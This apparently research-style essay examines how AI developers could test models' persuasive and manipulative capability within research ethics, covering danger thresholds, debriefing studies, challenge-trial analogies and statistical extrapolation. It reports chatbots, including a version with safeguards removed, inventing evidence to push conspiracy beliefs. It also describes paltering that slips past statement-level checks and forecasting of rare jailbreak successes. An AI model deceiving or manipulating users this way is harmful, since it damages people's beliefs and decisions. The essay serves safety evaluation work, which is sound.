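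xAI goes further on weaker evidence. From the codeword game, it concludes that "we do not believe that it poses significant risks due to advanced persuasion capabilities". The company presents this as a belief and not a finding, but no human took part in the test, and the section it concludes is about manipulating human beliefs. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published four months later, lists no test of persuasion or manipulation.

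## Whether danger thresholds require experiments that review boards forbid

Google DeepMind's tests could show that Gemini 3.1 Pro changed minds about as well as its predecessor in short, low-stakes conversations, but not whether it could bring about severe harm. A simple argument suggests that no experiment within the rules of research ethics could show this for any model:

1. A danger threshold for persuasion refers to severe harm.
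2. To show that a model is below the threshold, a developer needs a test that would reveal such harm if the model could cause it.
3. A test of that kind exposes participants to the harm.
4. Review boards rightly forbid researchers to expose participants to severe harm.

It follows that nobody can check, within the rules, that a model is below the threshold.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. But it applies only to reassuring results. If a chatbot persuaded nine in ten participants to give up their whole payment for nothing, its developer would have good reason to add safeguards without waiting for evidence that it could ruin someone.

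### Who accepts the premises

The first premise describes actual policy at Google DeepMind. Anthropic accepted the last two in *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). The company wrote that studying persuasion "in the wild" might require experiments with AI-generated disinformation campaigns, which it considered an unacceptable risk of real-world harm. In its own study, people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument of about 250 words. The claims were about topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration.

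In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the research organisation FAR.AI similarly considers experiments on people the most realistic kind of test, but notes that they "face ethical hurdles", especially on harmful subjects.

Linch comes closest to the second premise, reporting that practitioners find it hard to elicit a model's full abilities in the laboratory, partly because of ethical constraints. Linch also thinks that being unethical made the covert Reddit study more realistic than ordinary experiments, because persuasion that could cause a catastrophe would almost certainly be unethical and unfair too. On this view, tests that treat participants more ethically are less realistic.

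Other dangerous capabilities raise the same problem in a milder form. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) accept that researchers can't directly measure how much an AI system helps people make biological weapons or design misinformation campaigns, and they recommend safe substitutes, which they call proxy tasks. A biological test can stop short of the harm, for example by asking volunteers to do laboratory work on a harmless microbe, because nobody is hurt until someone releases a dangerous one. This is harder to do in a test of persuasion, because the decision researchers want to observe is often the one that causes the harm.

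### Defining the threshold differently

A developer can avoid the first premise by choosing a threshold that permitted experiments can measure. Drink-driving laws, for example, limit the alcohol in a driver's blood, which the police can measure without waiting for a crash. But the limit makes sense only because researchers have linked blood alcohol to crashes. A developer would need a similar link between, say, giving up a $3 bonus and losing one's savings.

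Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to build such links. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same dimensions and calculate how similar they are. They would then check whether results on a proxy task predict results on similar tasks before applying those results to less similar ones. The paper's example of a passing standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which means the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to fit the prediction.

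That is a low standard for a safety decision. Suppose the share of people who comply varies across harmful requests with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Someone who guessed the average every time would typically be wrong by about 10 points. A proxy that just met the standard would reduce the typical error only to about 8.7 points (10 × √0.75). Researchers could demand a better proxy, but they could check it only against outcomes that someone has measured. They might show that giving up a bonus predicts giving up $20 of one's own money, but they would still have to extrapolate from $20 to a life's savings.

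The paper's statistical advice is more useful. Because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. When a study finds no significant difference, they want researchers to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set in advance.

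Suppose a developer had to show that its chatbot raised compliance by less than 5 percentage points compared with flashcards. In a study the size of the one Google DeepMind used to assess Gemini 3 Pro, the margin of error for this test would be about 7 points if roughly half of each group complied. The model would therefore fail even if both groups complied at the same rate, because the study would be too small to rule out a 5-point increase.

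Developers could also judge how a model tries to influence people, whatever the result. El-Sayed and colleagues lay the groundwork for this by defining a manipulative output as one that meets three conditions:

- It is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
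- It is likely to undermine people's autonomy in thinking, or the quality or integrity of their decisions.

All three conditions concern what an output is likely to do, so evaluators can apply them to a transcript before anyone is harmed. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest red teaming, and training or prompting other models to recognise manipulation. They also give a moral reason for judging the process. Many philosophical accounts hold that manipulation is wrong in itself because it fails to respect a person's autonomy, even if other considerations can sometimes outweigh that wrong. On these accounts, a chatbot that shames someone into taking up a hobby wrongs them even if the hobby is healthy.

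Akbulut and colleagues add a practical reason: developers can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release but not its later consequences. They suggest that if manipulative behaviour had strongly predicted changes in belief, counting instances of it could have become a way to assess a model's likely impact. But they found no consistent relationship between the two.

Suppose one model uses manipulative tactics in 30% of its replies and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, while another uses them in 5% of its replies with a 20% chance. In every 1,000 replies, the first model manipulates 3 people and the second manipulates 10. An evaluator who counted only attempts would rate the first model as six times worse.

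A process-based threshold is therefore a good way to enforce a rule against models manipulating people, and developers can check it without breaking ethical rules. But it is a poor guide to worst-case persuasive capability, because a model that rarely manipulates anyone in tests may be very good at it when a fraudster asks.

### Acting without proof

The second premise matters only if a developer has to show that its model is below the threshold before releasing it. The developer could instead assume that the model has crossed the threshold and add the safeguards that would then be required. Google DeepMind's policy allows this when the evidence is inconclusive, and thezvi reports that the summary of its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon "cannot rule out various thresholds".

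How much doubt should trigger the safeguards depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model without them would be 20 times as bad as adding them to a harmless one, the developer should add them whenever it thinks the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The developer still has to estimate that chance, but it can make the decision without an experiment that exposes anyone to severe harm.

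The developer then has to show that the safeguards work, which is often easier to test. FAR.AI's Attempt-to-Persuade Eval measures whether a model agrees to argue for harmful positions, and it needs no human participants. Kowal and colleagues used it on recent models and found that OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation.

But a developer can't judge whether imperfect safeguards are good enough without some idea of what the model could do if they failed. Imagine that criminals try to use a model against a million people and that safeguards stop 95% of the attempts. Of the remaining 50,000 people, 50 would become victims if the model succeeded with one person in 1,000, and 2,500 would if it succeeded with one in 20. A developer that assumed the worst, that the model always succeeds, would have to stop 99.995% of attempts to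 limit the victims to 50.

Rejecting the second premise therefore lets a developer act sensibly, but the measurement is still missing. This approach also becomes burdensome if the developer has to restrict every new model because nobody can show which ones are harmless.

### Giving people false beliefs and taking them back

Experiments can also expose people to a real harm and then reverse it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots talk people into believing conspiracy theories and then corrected those beliefs.

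The team ran four experiments with a total of 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. An AI model summarised the theory in one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. Participants could send up to ten messages and could stop after two. They then rated their confidence in the theory again.

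In the first experiment, the chatbot was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that FAR.AI had retrained to remove nearly all its safeguards. The second used the standard version. In both, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they used the standard version again but told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
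|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 818 | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

The median conversation in the first experiment lasted about five minutes. The experiments had no control group that chatted about something unrelated, because earlier studies of this kind had found that such chats hardly changed people's beliefs.

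Some people moved much further than the average. In the first experiment, when the chatbot argued for a participant's theory, 7% moved at least 40 points towards it, or around 40 people if the groups were of equal size. When it argued against the theory, 16% moved at least 40 points away. Costello and colleagues suggest that large changes of mind may be easier to produce by arguing for the truth.

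The rating scale could explain part of that difference. Participants started at an average of 55, so on average they could rise by 45 points or fall by 55, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40. The 7% may therefore understate how many people the chatbot could have moved a long way. But some people may have moved the slider carelessly, and without a control group the researchers can't tell how many would have shifted by 40 points anyway.

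After the second rating, everyone who had heard arguments for their theory went through a two-stage debriefing. They first read that the AI might have used false or invented information and confirmed that they understood this. They then talked with a fresh copy of the model, which had the whole earlier conversation and the persuader's secret instructions and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, the debriefing reduced belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it reduced belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level.

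One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The chatbot raised that confidence to 99%, and it fell to 10% after the debriefing.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology's review committee ruled the research exempt from full review. Ethics rules therefore allow researchers to give people false beliefs on purpose, at least when the belief is about something like a faked moon landing and the correction comes within minutes. If a threshold referred only to beliefs like these, the third premise would be false, because the test would expose people to the harm only briefly.

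### What the debriefing leaves open

The average belief can return to its starting point even if some participants' beliefs do not. Suppose that ten people each gain 14 points of belief. If the debriefing takes nine of them to 8 points below their starting level and has no effect on the tenth, the average ends 5.8 points below the start, as in the first experiment, but one person in ten leaves with the full 14-point gain. To rule this out, researchers would have to report how many people remained well above their first rating, and follow up with them.

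What we compare the final beliefs with also matters. In the first experiment, people who only heard arguments against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about 6 points lower than those who first heard arguments for it and then a correction. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the chatbot could also invent evidence when it argued against a theory, but it suggests that the correction may not have fully undone the effect of the arguments in favour. Belief in other conspiracy theories and trust in AI also rose after the chatbot argued for a theory. The third rating covered only the theory the participant had discussed, so we cannot tell from it whether the debriefing reversed these side effects.

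Participants gave all their ratings in one session. If the correction fades faster than the false belief, some of the effect could return a week later. Participants had also just learned that the chatbot might have deceived them, and some may have lowered their ratings to avoid looking gullible. A cheap follow-up survey would address both problems.

Debriefing is much less useful when a belief leads to an irreversible act. A person who learns that a chatbot lied about their medicine can change their mind, but that doesn't undo the damage from a month without treatment. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues avoided causing even a mild public act. They considered it unethical to get anyone to publish conspiracy theories, so they asked people to write a social media post and say how likely they were to share it.

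Debriefing may not undo lasting attachment to a chatbot. A five-minute correction can rebut a claim about aircraft, but the affection someone develops over six months of confiding in a chatbot isn't a factual claim. Telling them that the relationship was an experiment might end it and still leave them grieving, so the debriefing could be the most painful part of the study. A more determined manipulator could also prepare its target to distrust anyone who later offered a correction, though none of these experiments tested a chatbot that did this.

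Researchers can sometimes prevent a loss, which is safer than repairing it. Companies already do this when they send staff fake phishing emails with links that lead to a training page. A persuasion study could likewise let a participant authorise a $500 transfer and cancel it before any money moved. The participant would make a realistic decision without losing money, though being fooled might hurt their self-respect.

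Interception works only if participants believe that the money is really at stake, so the study has to deceive them. A board can approve unannounced deception only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, and learning that they nearly gave $500 to a fraudster might distress participants too much for the study to qualify. Interception also works only for acts that have to pass through something the researchers control, such as a payment system, so it could not safely be used for self-harm.

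### What the experiments show about safeguards

The conspiracy experiments also tested whether developers can make a model less persuasive without knowing how persuasive it can be. Telling GPT-4o to be truthful reduced its persuasive effect by roughly two thirds when it argued for a theory, but changed that effect little when it argued against one. Part of the reduction came from refusals. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not try to argue for the theory, and these conversations on average made people believe the theory less.

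When the truthful version did argue for a conspiracy theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect. It appears to have achieved this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context, a practice known as paltering. A safeguard that checks each statement separately can miss paltering, because accurate statements can together create a false impression.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked with one of four newer models, which kept their usual safeguards and were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Claude complied in 97% of conversations, although Kowal and colleagues had found that Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics. Developers therefore have to test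 refusals separately for each kind of harmful request.

These results make it more reasonable to rely on safeguards, since researchers measured a large reduction in harmful persuasion without seriously hurting anyone. But GPT-5.2's low score is reassuring only while its safeguards hold, because it is very weak evidence of how persuasive the model would be if someone removed them.

### Volunteers who agree to be harmed

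Review boards allow some experiments that deliberately harm people. In a human challenge trial, researchers infect healthy volunteers with a disease such as influenza, malaria or cholera, often to test a vaccine. They can learn from a few dozen people what might otherwise require thousands, because they don't have to wait for participants to catch the disease naturally. British researchers began infecting young adults with the coronavirus in 2021, when doctors had few good treatments for it.

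If people may volunteer to catch malaria, perhaps they may also volunteer to be manipulated. The comparison is fair in some respects. In both cases, the volunteers accept a personal risk mainly for the benefit of others, and researchers can start with a low dose. A persuasion study could begin with small losses and raise the stakes only if earlier participants had recovered well. The conditions differ in other ways:

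| | Challenge trial | Manipulation study with consent |
|---|---|---|
| The harm | An illness whose usual course doctors know | A decision whose consequences depend on the person's life |
| Limits on the harm | A controlled dose, monitoring and treatment | A cap on losses, interception and debriefing |
| Participants | Healthy people at low risk | Probably resilient people, though the worst case concerns vulnerable ones |
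| Other people | Isolation can prevent the disease from spreading | Family members may share a loss, and false beliefs can spread |
| Effect of knowing | The pathogen infects people whether or not they expect it | People who expect manipulation may resist it |

Challenge trials don't measure the worst case either. Researchers choose young, healthy volunteers, who are unlikely to become seriously ill, and then infer how well a vaccine would protect older or sicker people. Medical researchers accept that inference partly because other evidence, such as vaccine trials in older people and records of natural infections, can support it.

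The last row of the table describes the most serious problem for persuasion research. Informed consent puts people on guard against a manipulator and could remove the effect that the researchers want to measure, whereas signing a consent form doesn't change how a volunteer's immune system responds.

Researchers might be able to correct for the effect of warning volunteers. Suppose that 20% of unwarned people and 15% of warned people comply with a harmless request. The warning has cut compliance to three quarters of its original level. If 6% of warned volunteers then comply with a riskier request, the figure without a warning might be about 8% (6 ÷ 0.75). This assumes that a warning has the same proportional effect on both requests. A fraud that depends entirely on secrecy breaks the assumption. If no warned volunteer falls for it, researchers can't use this method to estimate how many unwarned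 people would.

General warnings may weaken persuasion less than specific ones. Participants in the conspiracy experiments saw a consent form warning that information in the study might not be accurate, and they knew they were talking to an AI, yet the chatbots still had large effects. Since every participant saw the warning, we can't tell how much larger the effects would have been without it.

Researchers could also ask for consent long before the manipulation. Volunteers might agree that somebody will try to deceive them within the next six months, without learning when or how. Many would be suspicious for a week or two and then forget. When a strange request arrived, they could still reason that it was probably part of the experiment and that the researchers would protect them. People who sign up for such a study might also be unusually confident that nobody could fool them, which would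 make them a poor guide to how fraud affects others.

Participants must also be free to withdraw consent at any time, but manipulation works by impairing the judgement they would use to decide whether to leave. Infection studies mostly avoid this problem, because a volunteer with a fever can still ask to stop. A chatbot that has made someone dependent on it may also have made them unwilling to quit. An independent monitor could end the study on the participant's behalf, much as doctors end a malaria trial by giving treatment, but would have to recognise when attachment had become harmful.

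The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Boards can approve a serious risk if volunteers understand it and researchers can control it, but not if the study has to keep the volunteers ignorant of it. The worst cases of AI persuasion often depend on that ignorance.

### Building the manipulator

Even if a board found an acceptable way to run such a study, researchers would have to build the most manipulative model they could to learn the most a model could do, and that model would itself be dangerous. Someone could steal it or copy its training methods. Challenge trials pose a similar risk, but they usually use a pathogen that is already circulating, whereas the manipulative model might not exist until researchers built it.

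If a specially trained model defrauded 3% of its targets, compared with 2% for models that criminals already have, a thief who used it on a million people would create 10,000 additional victims. With a 1% chance of theft, building the model would add 100 victims on average, so the study is worthwhile only if its results would spare more people than that. The calculation depends heavily on the gap between the two success rates, which nobody knows before building the model.

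In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o was not significantly more persuasive with its safeguards removed than in its standard form, so someone who stole the retrained version would probably have gained little they could not already get. Likewise, the most persuasive prompt in Anthropic's 2024 study simply allowed the model to make up facts and sources, which any fraudster could think of. A model trained on thousands of successful attempts to get people to act against their interests could be far more dangerous than either. It would also provide the best evidence of worst-case persuasive capability, so the most informative experiments are likely to be the most hazardous.

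Keeping the results secret would reduce the hazard. A contributor to the forum thread *Can we predict persuasiveness better than Anthropic* thinks many tests of this kind are unsafe to publish, and suggests sharing improved methods only with safety organisations. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to store study plans securely and have independent experts review the methods before researchers collect data.

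However, secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's conclusions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's policy, already criticises the policy for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Giving an outside reviewer access to the full results could reduce this problem without publishing a guide to manipulation. A developer could also delete the trained manipulator after the study, but it would then have to build another to test later safeguards.

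## Extrapolating along severity, duration, rarity and model capability

Researchers who are not allowed to run a dangerous experiment in full can run the first part, stop where the rules require, and estimate what would have happened in the rest. The best-known attempt was a study of obedience.

### Stopping at 150 volts

In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give another man an electric shock for each wrong answer, raising the voltage by 15 volts each time until they reached 450. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. In Experiment 5, the actor first demanded to be let out at 150 volts. Of the 40 participants, 33 went past that point, and 26 of those 33 (79%) continued to 450.

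Review boards later discouraged or prevented other researchers from repeating this work, according to Elms (2009). Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, got around the problem by repeating Experiment 5 only up to 150 volts. He ended each session once the participant had either refused to go on or shown that they would. In his main condition, 28 of 40 people were ready to continue. Multiplying by Milgram's 79% gives an estimate of how many would have gone to the end:

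- Milgram: 82.5% × 79% = 65%
- Burger, projected: 70% × 79% = 55%

Burger's data show only that the answer lies between 0% and 70%. Combining them with Milgram's figure gives an estimate of 55%, with a range of about 42% to 72% after allowing for chance in two small samples.

The estimate also assumes that the 79% still held 45 years later. If the extra people who stopped at 150 volts in Burger's study would have gone only a little further in Milgram's day before stopping, full obedience would still be 65%. Burger also screened out volunteers who seemed likely to find the session distressing, and nobody knows how they would have behaved after 150 volts.

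Miller, in *Reflections on "Replicating Milgram" (Burger, 2009)*, calls the method the "150-volt solution" and thinks it could revive research that had almost stopped for decades. But the method works only because Milgram had already run the full experiment. Burger took his most important number, and any faults in it, from a study that no review board would approve today. If Orne and Holland were right that many volunteers in such experiments never believed they were hurting anyone, the 55% has the same weakness.

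No study of AI persuasion has followed people from small requests to extreme ones, as Milgram's experiments did for obedience. Researchers can measure how many people take a small first step, such as giving a chatbot $3, but to estimate the worst case they also need to know how many of those people would go on to lose their savings. Records of real fraud might help estimate that proportion, since fraudsters often ask for a small payment first.

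However, such records mostly cover people who complained. Suppose 1,000 people send a fraudster a small sum and 50 go on to lose their savings. If all 50 report it, but only 50 of the other 950 do, the police will have 100 cases, half of them ruinous. The rate of ruin after a first payment will be 50% in the police files, although the true rate is 5%. An experimenter who found that 10% of participants gave up their bonus, and who applied the rate from the files, would project that 5% of people could be ruined, instead of 0.5%.

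The records would also describe human fraudsters. A chatbot might be better than they are at getting the first payment and worse at getting the tenth, or the other way round.

### Harder pressure and larger requests

Without a figure like Milgram's, researchers can try to fit a curve to the permitted results and extend it. Toxicologists do something similar when they give animals several doses of a chemical, some high enough to do obvious harm, and fit a curve to the responses. They usually want to know about much lower doses, because people might swallow only traces of the chemical. For many chemicals, they find the highest dose that did no visible harm and divide it by 100, allowing a factor of 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people.

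Toxicologists often disagree about which curve to use, but they know what happens at a dose of zero and have observed harm at higher doses, so they are filling in a gap between two known points. Persuasion researchers have to extend the curve upwards, beyond any dose that anyone has measured, and cannot tell how far the highest permitted dose lies below a harmful one.

In persuasion, the dose could be how hard the chatbot presses. Suppose that level 1 is a one-sided argument, level 2 adds false urgency, and level 5 exploits someone's grief. Review boards allow levels 1 and 2, which move people by 2 and 4 points on the usual 0–100 scale. At least three curves fit those results:

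| Pressure | Straight line | Doubling | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (permitted) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (permitted) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 4.9 |

If *s* is the level of pressure, the straight line is 2*s* and the doubling curve is 2^*s*. The third is 5*s*^2.585 / (1.5 + *s*^2.585), an S-shaped curve of a kind common in pharmacology, and it never exceeds 5. All three fit the permitted data perfectly, so a larger study at levels 1 and 2 would not help to choose between them.

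A study at level 3 would help a great deal, if an ethics board allowed it. It would need a margin of error of about one point to distinguish an effect of 4.6 points from one of 6. With the usual spread in ratings, that takes roughly 5,600 people in each group, or fewer if the researchers adjust for starting ratings. Such a study would be expensive but feasible. Even if a curve correctly predicted the result at level 3, the effect could depart from it before level 5.

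Choosing the right kind of curve doesn't remove the error either. Suppose researchers knew the relation was a straight line and measured levels 1 and 2 in separate experiments, each to within one point either way. Extending the line to level 5 multiplies the margin of error by five, so the prediction is 10 points, give or take 5.

Google DeepMind's 2026 study and the earlier one by Sabour and colleagues roughly compared level 1 with level 2. Manipulative tactics added little in most of their comparisons. That looks more like the levelling curve than the doubling one, though the low stakes may have hidden a larger effect.

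Severity can also refer to how much the chatbot asks for. Compliance presumably falls as the request grows, but the expected harm may still rise. Suppose that a chatbot persuades an extra 10% of people to give up $3, and that each tenfold increase in the sum cuts this share by 40%:

| Sum requested | Extra people who comply | Average loss per person approached |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 10% | $0.30 |
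| $30 | 6% | $1.80 |
| $300 | 3.6% | $10.80 |
| $3,000 | 2.2% | $65 |
| $30,000 | 1.3% | $389 |

The average loss keeps rising unless compliance falls by at least 90% at each tenfold step. Researchers could probably get permission to test $3 and $30, and comparing the two would show whether compliance drops that steeply at the bottom of the scale. People might behave differently near the top. Someone who treats $3 and $30 almost the same may become very careful at $3,000, when they have to transfer money from savings.

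Money provides a natural unit of severity, but there is no obvious way to say whether giving up a medicine for a week is two or ten times as severe as trying a food supplement. The shape of any curve depends on how far apart researchers place such acts.

### Longer contact

The shortest treatment in this research is a single written message. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. This suggests that more contact has more effect, although a conversation also lets the model answer objections.

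Neither figure says much about contact that lasts for months. The answer depends on how fast each effect fades and whether the next conversation builds on what remains. Suppose that one conversation moves someone by 10 points, that 40% of the effect survives until the next month, and that the person talks with the chatbot once a month. Three accounts of what happens are all plausible:

- The chatbot runs out of new arguments, so each conversation only restores the original effect. The shift is 10 points after the second conversation and 10 after the twelfth.
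- Each conversation adds a fresh 10 points to what remains. The shift is 14 points after the second and levels off at nearly 17.
- The person comes to trust the chatbot, so each conversation adds 10% more than the last. The shift is 15 points after the second and 45 after the twelfth.

A study that stopped after two conversations would have to distinguish between 14 and 15 points in order to predict whether a year of contact produces 17 points or 45.

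The second account fails if the conversations are frequent. An effect that fades smoothly to 40% in a month keeps about 81% of its strength after a week, so weekly conversations would push the shift up to about 52 points. Daily ones would push it above 300 points on a 100-point scale. Somewhere between monthly and daily contact, each new conversation must start to add less. Permitted experiments could look for that point using harmless topics, since a large number of conversations is easier to defend to a review board than a harmful outcome.

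Researchers now know more about how fast these effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people who had taken part in their debating and canvassing experiments. Among the 2,782 who rated the political issues again, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect of the fundraising conversations on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

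The remaining 1.9 points are small, but more than we would expect if the effect faded at a constant rate. If GPT-4o's effect kept shrinking to 40% of its size every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months. The 2026 study found 14% remaining. The two studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the effect fades quickly and part lasts. The lasting part could build up over many conversations.

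This follow-up measured how much of one session's effect remained, but did not test whether the effects of repeated persuasion on the same subject add up. Kalla's eight-week field experiment comes closer to testing this. Its covert chatbot had almost no effect, but it argued its case only when the subject happened to come up. To fit a curve for repeated contact, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one, two, four or eight conversations on the same topic.

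The number of checkable claims may also be a better measure of the dose than time. In their 2026 coaching study, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI replies to the length and speed of a human debater's. These conversations had nearly as many turns as the unrestricted ones (6.4 against 6.5) but moved people 4.2 points less. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect.

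Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, coincided with a rise from about 9.7 to 13.9 points. Tripling it again would produce about 18 points if each tripling adds the same amount, as in the researchers' curve, or about 26 if each claim adds the same amount. It may not be possible to present that many claims in one sitting. At 294 words per reply, the unrestricted AI already gave people about 1,900 words to read, which takes about eight minutes at an ordinary reading speed. Three times as much would take about 24 minutes, and people would need to stay interested.

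Measuring dose by the number of claims also applies only to arguments about policy. If a chatbot spent six months winning a lonely person's affection, a researcher who counted its claims would miss the attachment that had built up.

### Rare people and rare replies

The worst case may be rare, such as the one user in a million who is most easily persuaded. Engineers face a similar problem when they build a river wall to withstand a once-in-500-years flood but have only 80 years of data. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest observations. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. In the first, very large values become rare quickly and regularly. In the second, they become rare slowly, so the next record may be far above the last. In the third, there is a fixed maximum. If researchers can identify the pattern from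 their largest values, they can estimate the largest value in a much bigger sample.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied this to chatbots. A company may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to answer billions, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still occur many times in use. Among other things, the team wanted to predict how likely the worst query in a large set was to elicit instructions for making a dangerous chemical.

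The method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that fails on the first attempt may succeed once in 1,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this rate the query's elicitation probability. Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each one into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
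3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Draw a straight line through these ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

A straight line on this plot means that the exponent of *p* shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that the best query in 100 works once in 10,000 attempts, or 10^−4, and the best in 1,000 works once in 1,000, or 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. At the same rate, the best query in 10,000 would have an exponent of −2.25 and work about once in 180 attempts, and the best in 100,000 would have an exponent of about −1.69 and work about once in 49. A tester who saw no successful attack in 1,000 queries could therefore anticipate successful attacks among a larger number of queries.

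Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by generating up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, forecasting from a small part of them, and comparing the result with the rest. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all their settings for this test. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of the most dangerous ones, underestimated it 72% of the time.

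Such accuracy would be very useful for persuasion. Costello and colleagues published the full distribution of individual belief changes from their first conspiracy experiment, including the 7% of people who moved at least 40 points towards a theory. At least three problems make it hard to estimate the largest shift in a million people by extending a line through the ten largest shifts in these data.

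The first problem is noise. Jones and colleagues could put the same query to a model hundreds of times, and each time it started afresh. A person who has talked with a persuasive chatbot remembers the conversation, so researchers get only one change in rating, which mixes the chatbot's effect with careless use of the rating slider. Suppose a chatbot has no effect at all and changes in people's ratings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest rise among 1,000 people would be about 32 points, and the largest among a million would be about 49. An extreme value forecast might predict the second figure quite well, even though the chatbot had persuaded nobody.

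A control group would show how much ratings vary without any persuasion, and taking several ratings from each person would reduce that variation. Researchers could also make many small, unrelated requests of each person and use the share they agree to as a measure of susceptibility. But someone with a 2% chance of agreeing to each request would refuse all 50 about 36% of the time, and most people would have guessed the study's purpose after the first dozen.

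The scale also ends at 100. One of Costello and colleagues' participants went from 49 to 99, which is almost as far as the scale allowed. In a larger study, extreme value theory would correctly predict that the largest rise is close to the maximum possible, but that adds nothing to what the scale's limit already implies. Two people who both reach 99 may also differ greatly in what they would do as a result. Forecasting needs an outcome that can keep rising, such as how much money someone gives or how many hours they spend. In permitted experiments, researchers cap those outcomes too.

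The third obstacle is the requirement that the test cases come from the same population as the cases in the forecast. Jones and colleagues assume this and say that they did not study what happens when the assumption fails. It fails in persuasion research because ethics review excludes the most vulnerable people. A forecast from healthy volunteers would describe the most susceptible person among a million healthy volunteers. Someone in the middle of a psychotic episode is outside that population, so extrapolating further would not account for them.

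The method works better for predicting what the model will say than how people will respond. A developer could use it to forecast how often, in a billion conversations, a chatbot would urge a user to stop taking medicine or to keep a secret from their family. This requires only test queries and the model's replies, so nobody has to be harmed. The forecast could still be wrong, because real users may write differently from the test queries, and people who deliberately attack a model change their approach when it fails. A forecast of 1,000 such replies would indicate how many people might receive dangerous advice, but not how many would follow it.

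### More capable models

A developer also has to judge models that don't exist yet. In March 2025, it looked as though models would become more persuasive only slowly. In an experiment described by Bocconi University, nearly 26,000 Americans read short political messages from 24 language models of very different sizes. The messages moved opinion by 5.77 points on average, about as much as messages written by people. The best models were only slightly more persuasive than much smaller ones, mainly because they were better at producing a coherent message on the right subject. Once a model could do that, size hardly mattered, and the team predicted that models ten times as large as the biggest then available would gain less than one point.

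The 2025 experiments on conversations, which appeared in *Science* that December, found more room for improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues separated several things that could make a model more persuasive:

| Change to the model | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.59 |
| Different post-training of GPT-4o by OpenAI | 3.50 |
| Reward model, added to open models | 2.32 |
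| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Instruction to supply information | 2.29 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |

The second row compares two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers believed to be the same size. The study also used a reward model, a second model that predicts how far each possible reply will change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing to their persuasiveness.

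Hackenburg and colleagues measured these gains against different starting points, so we can't add them up. They estimated the effect of the best combination directly, choosing it with one part of the data and measuring it with another so that chance would not inflate the result. The combination moved people by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and by 26.1 points among those who had initially disagreed. For political opinions, this is a fair estimate of what a determined campaign could have achieved with the models of early 2025.

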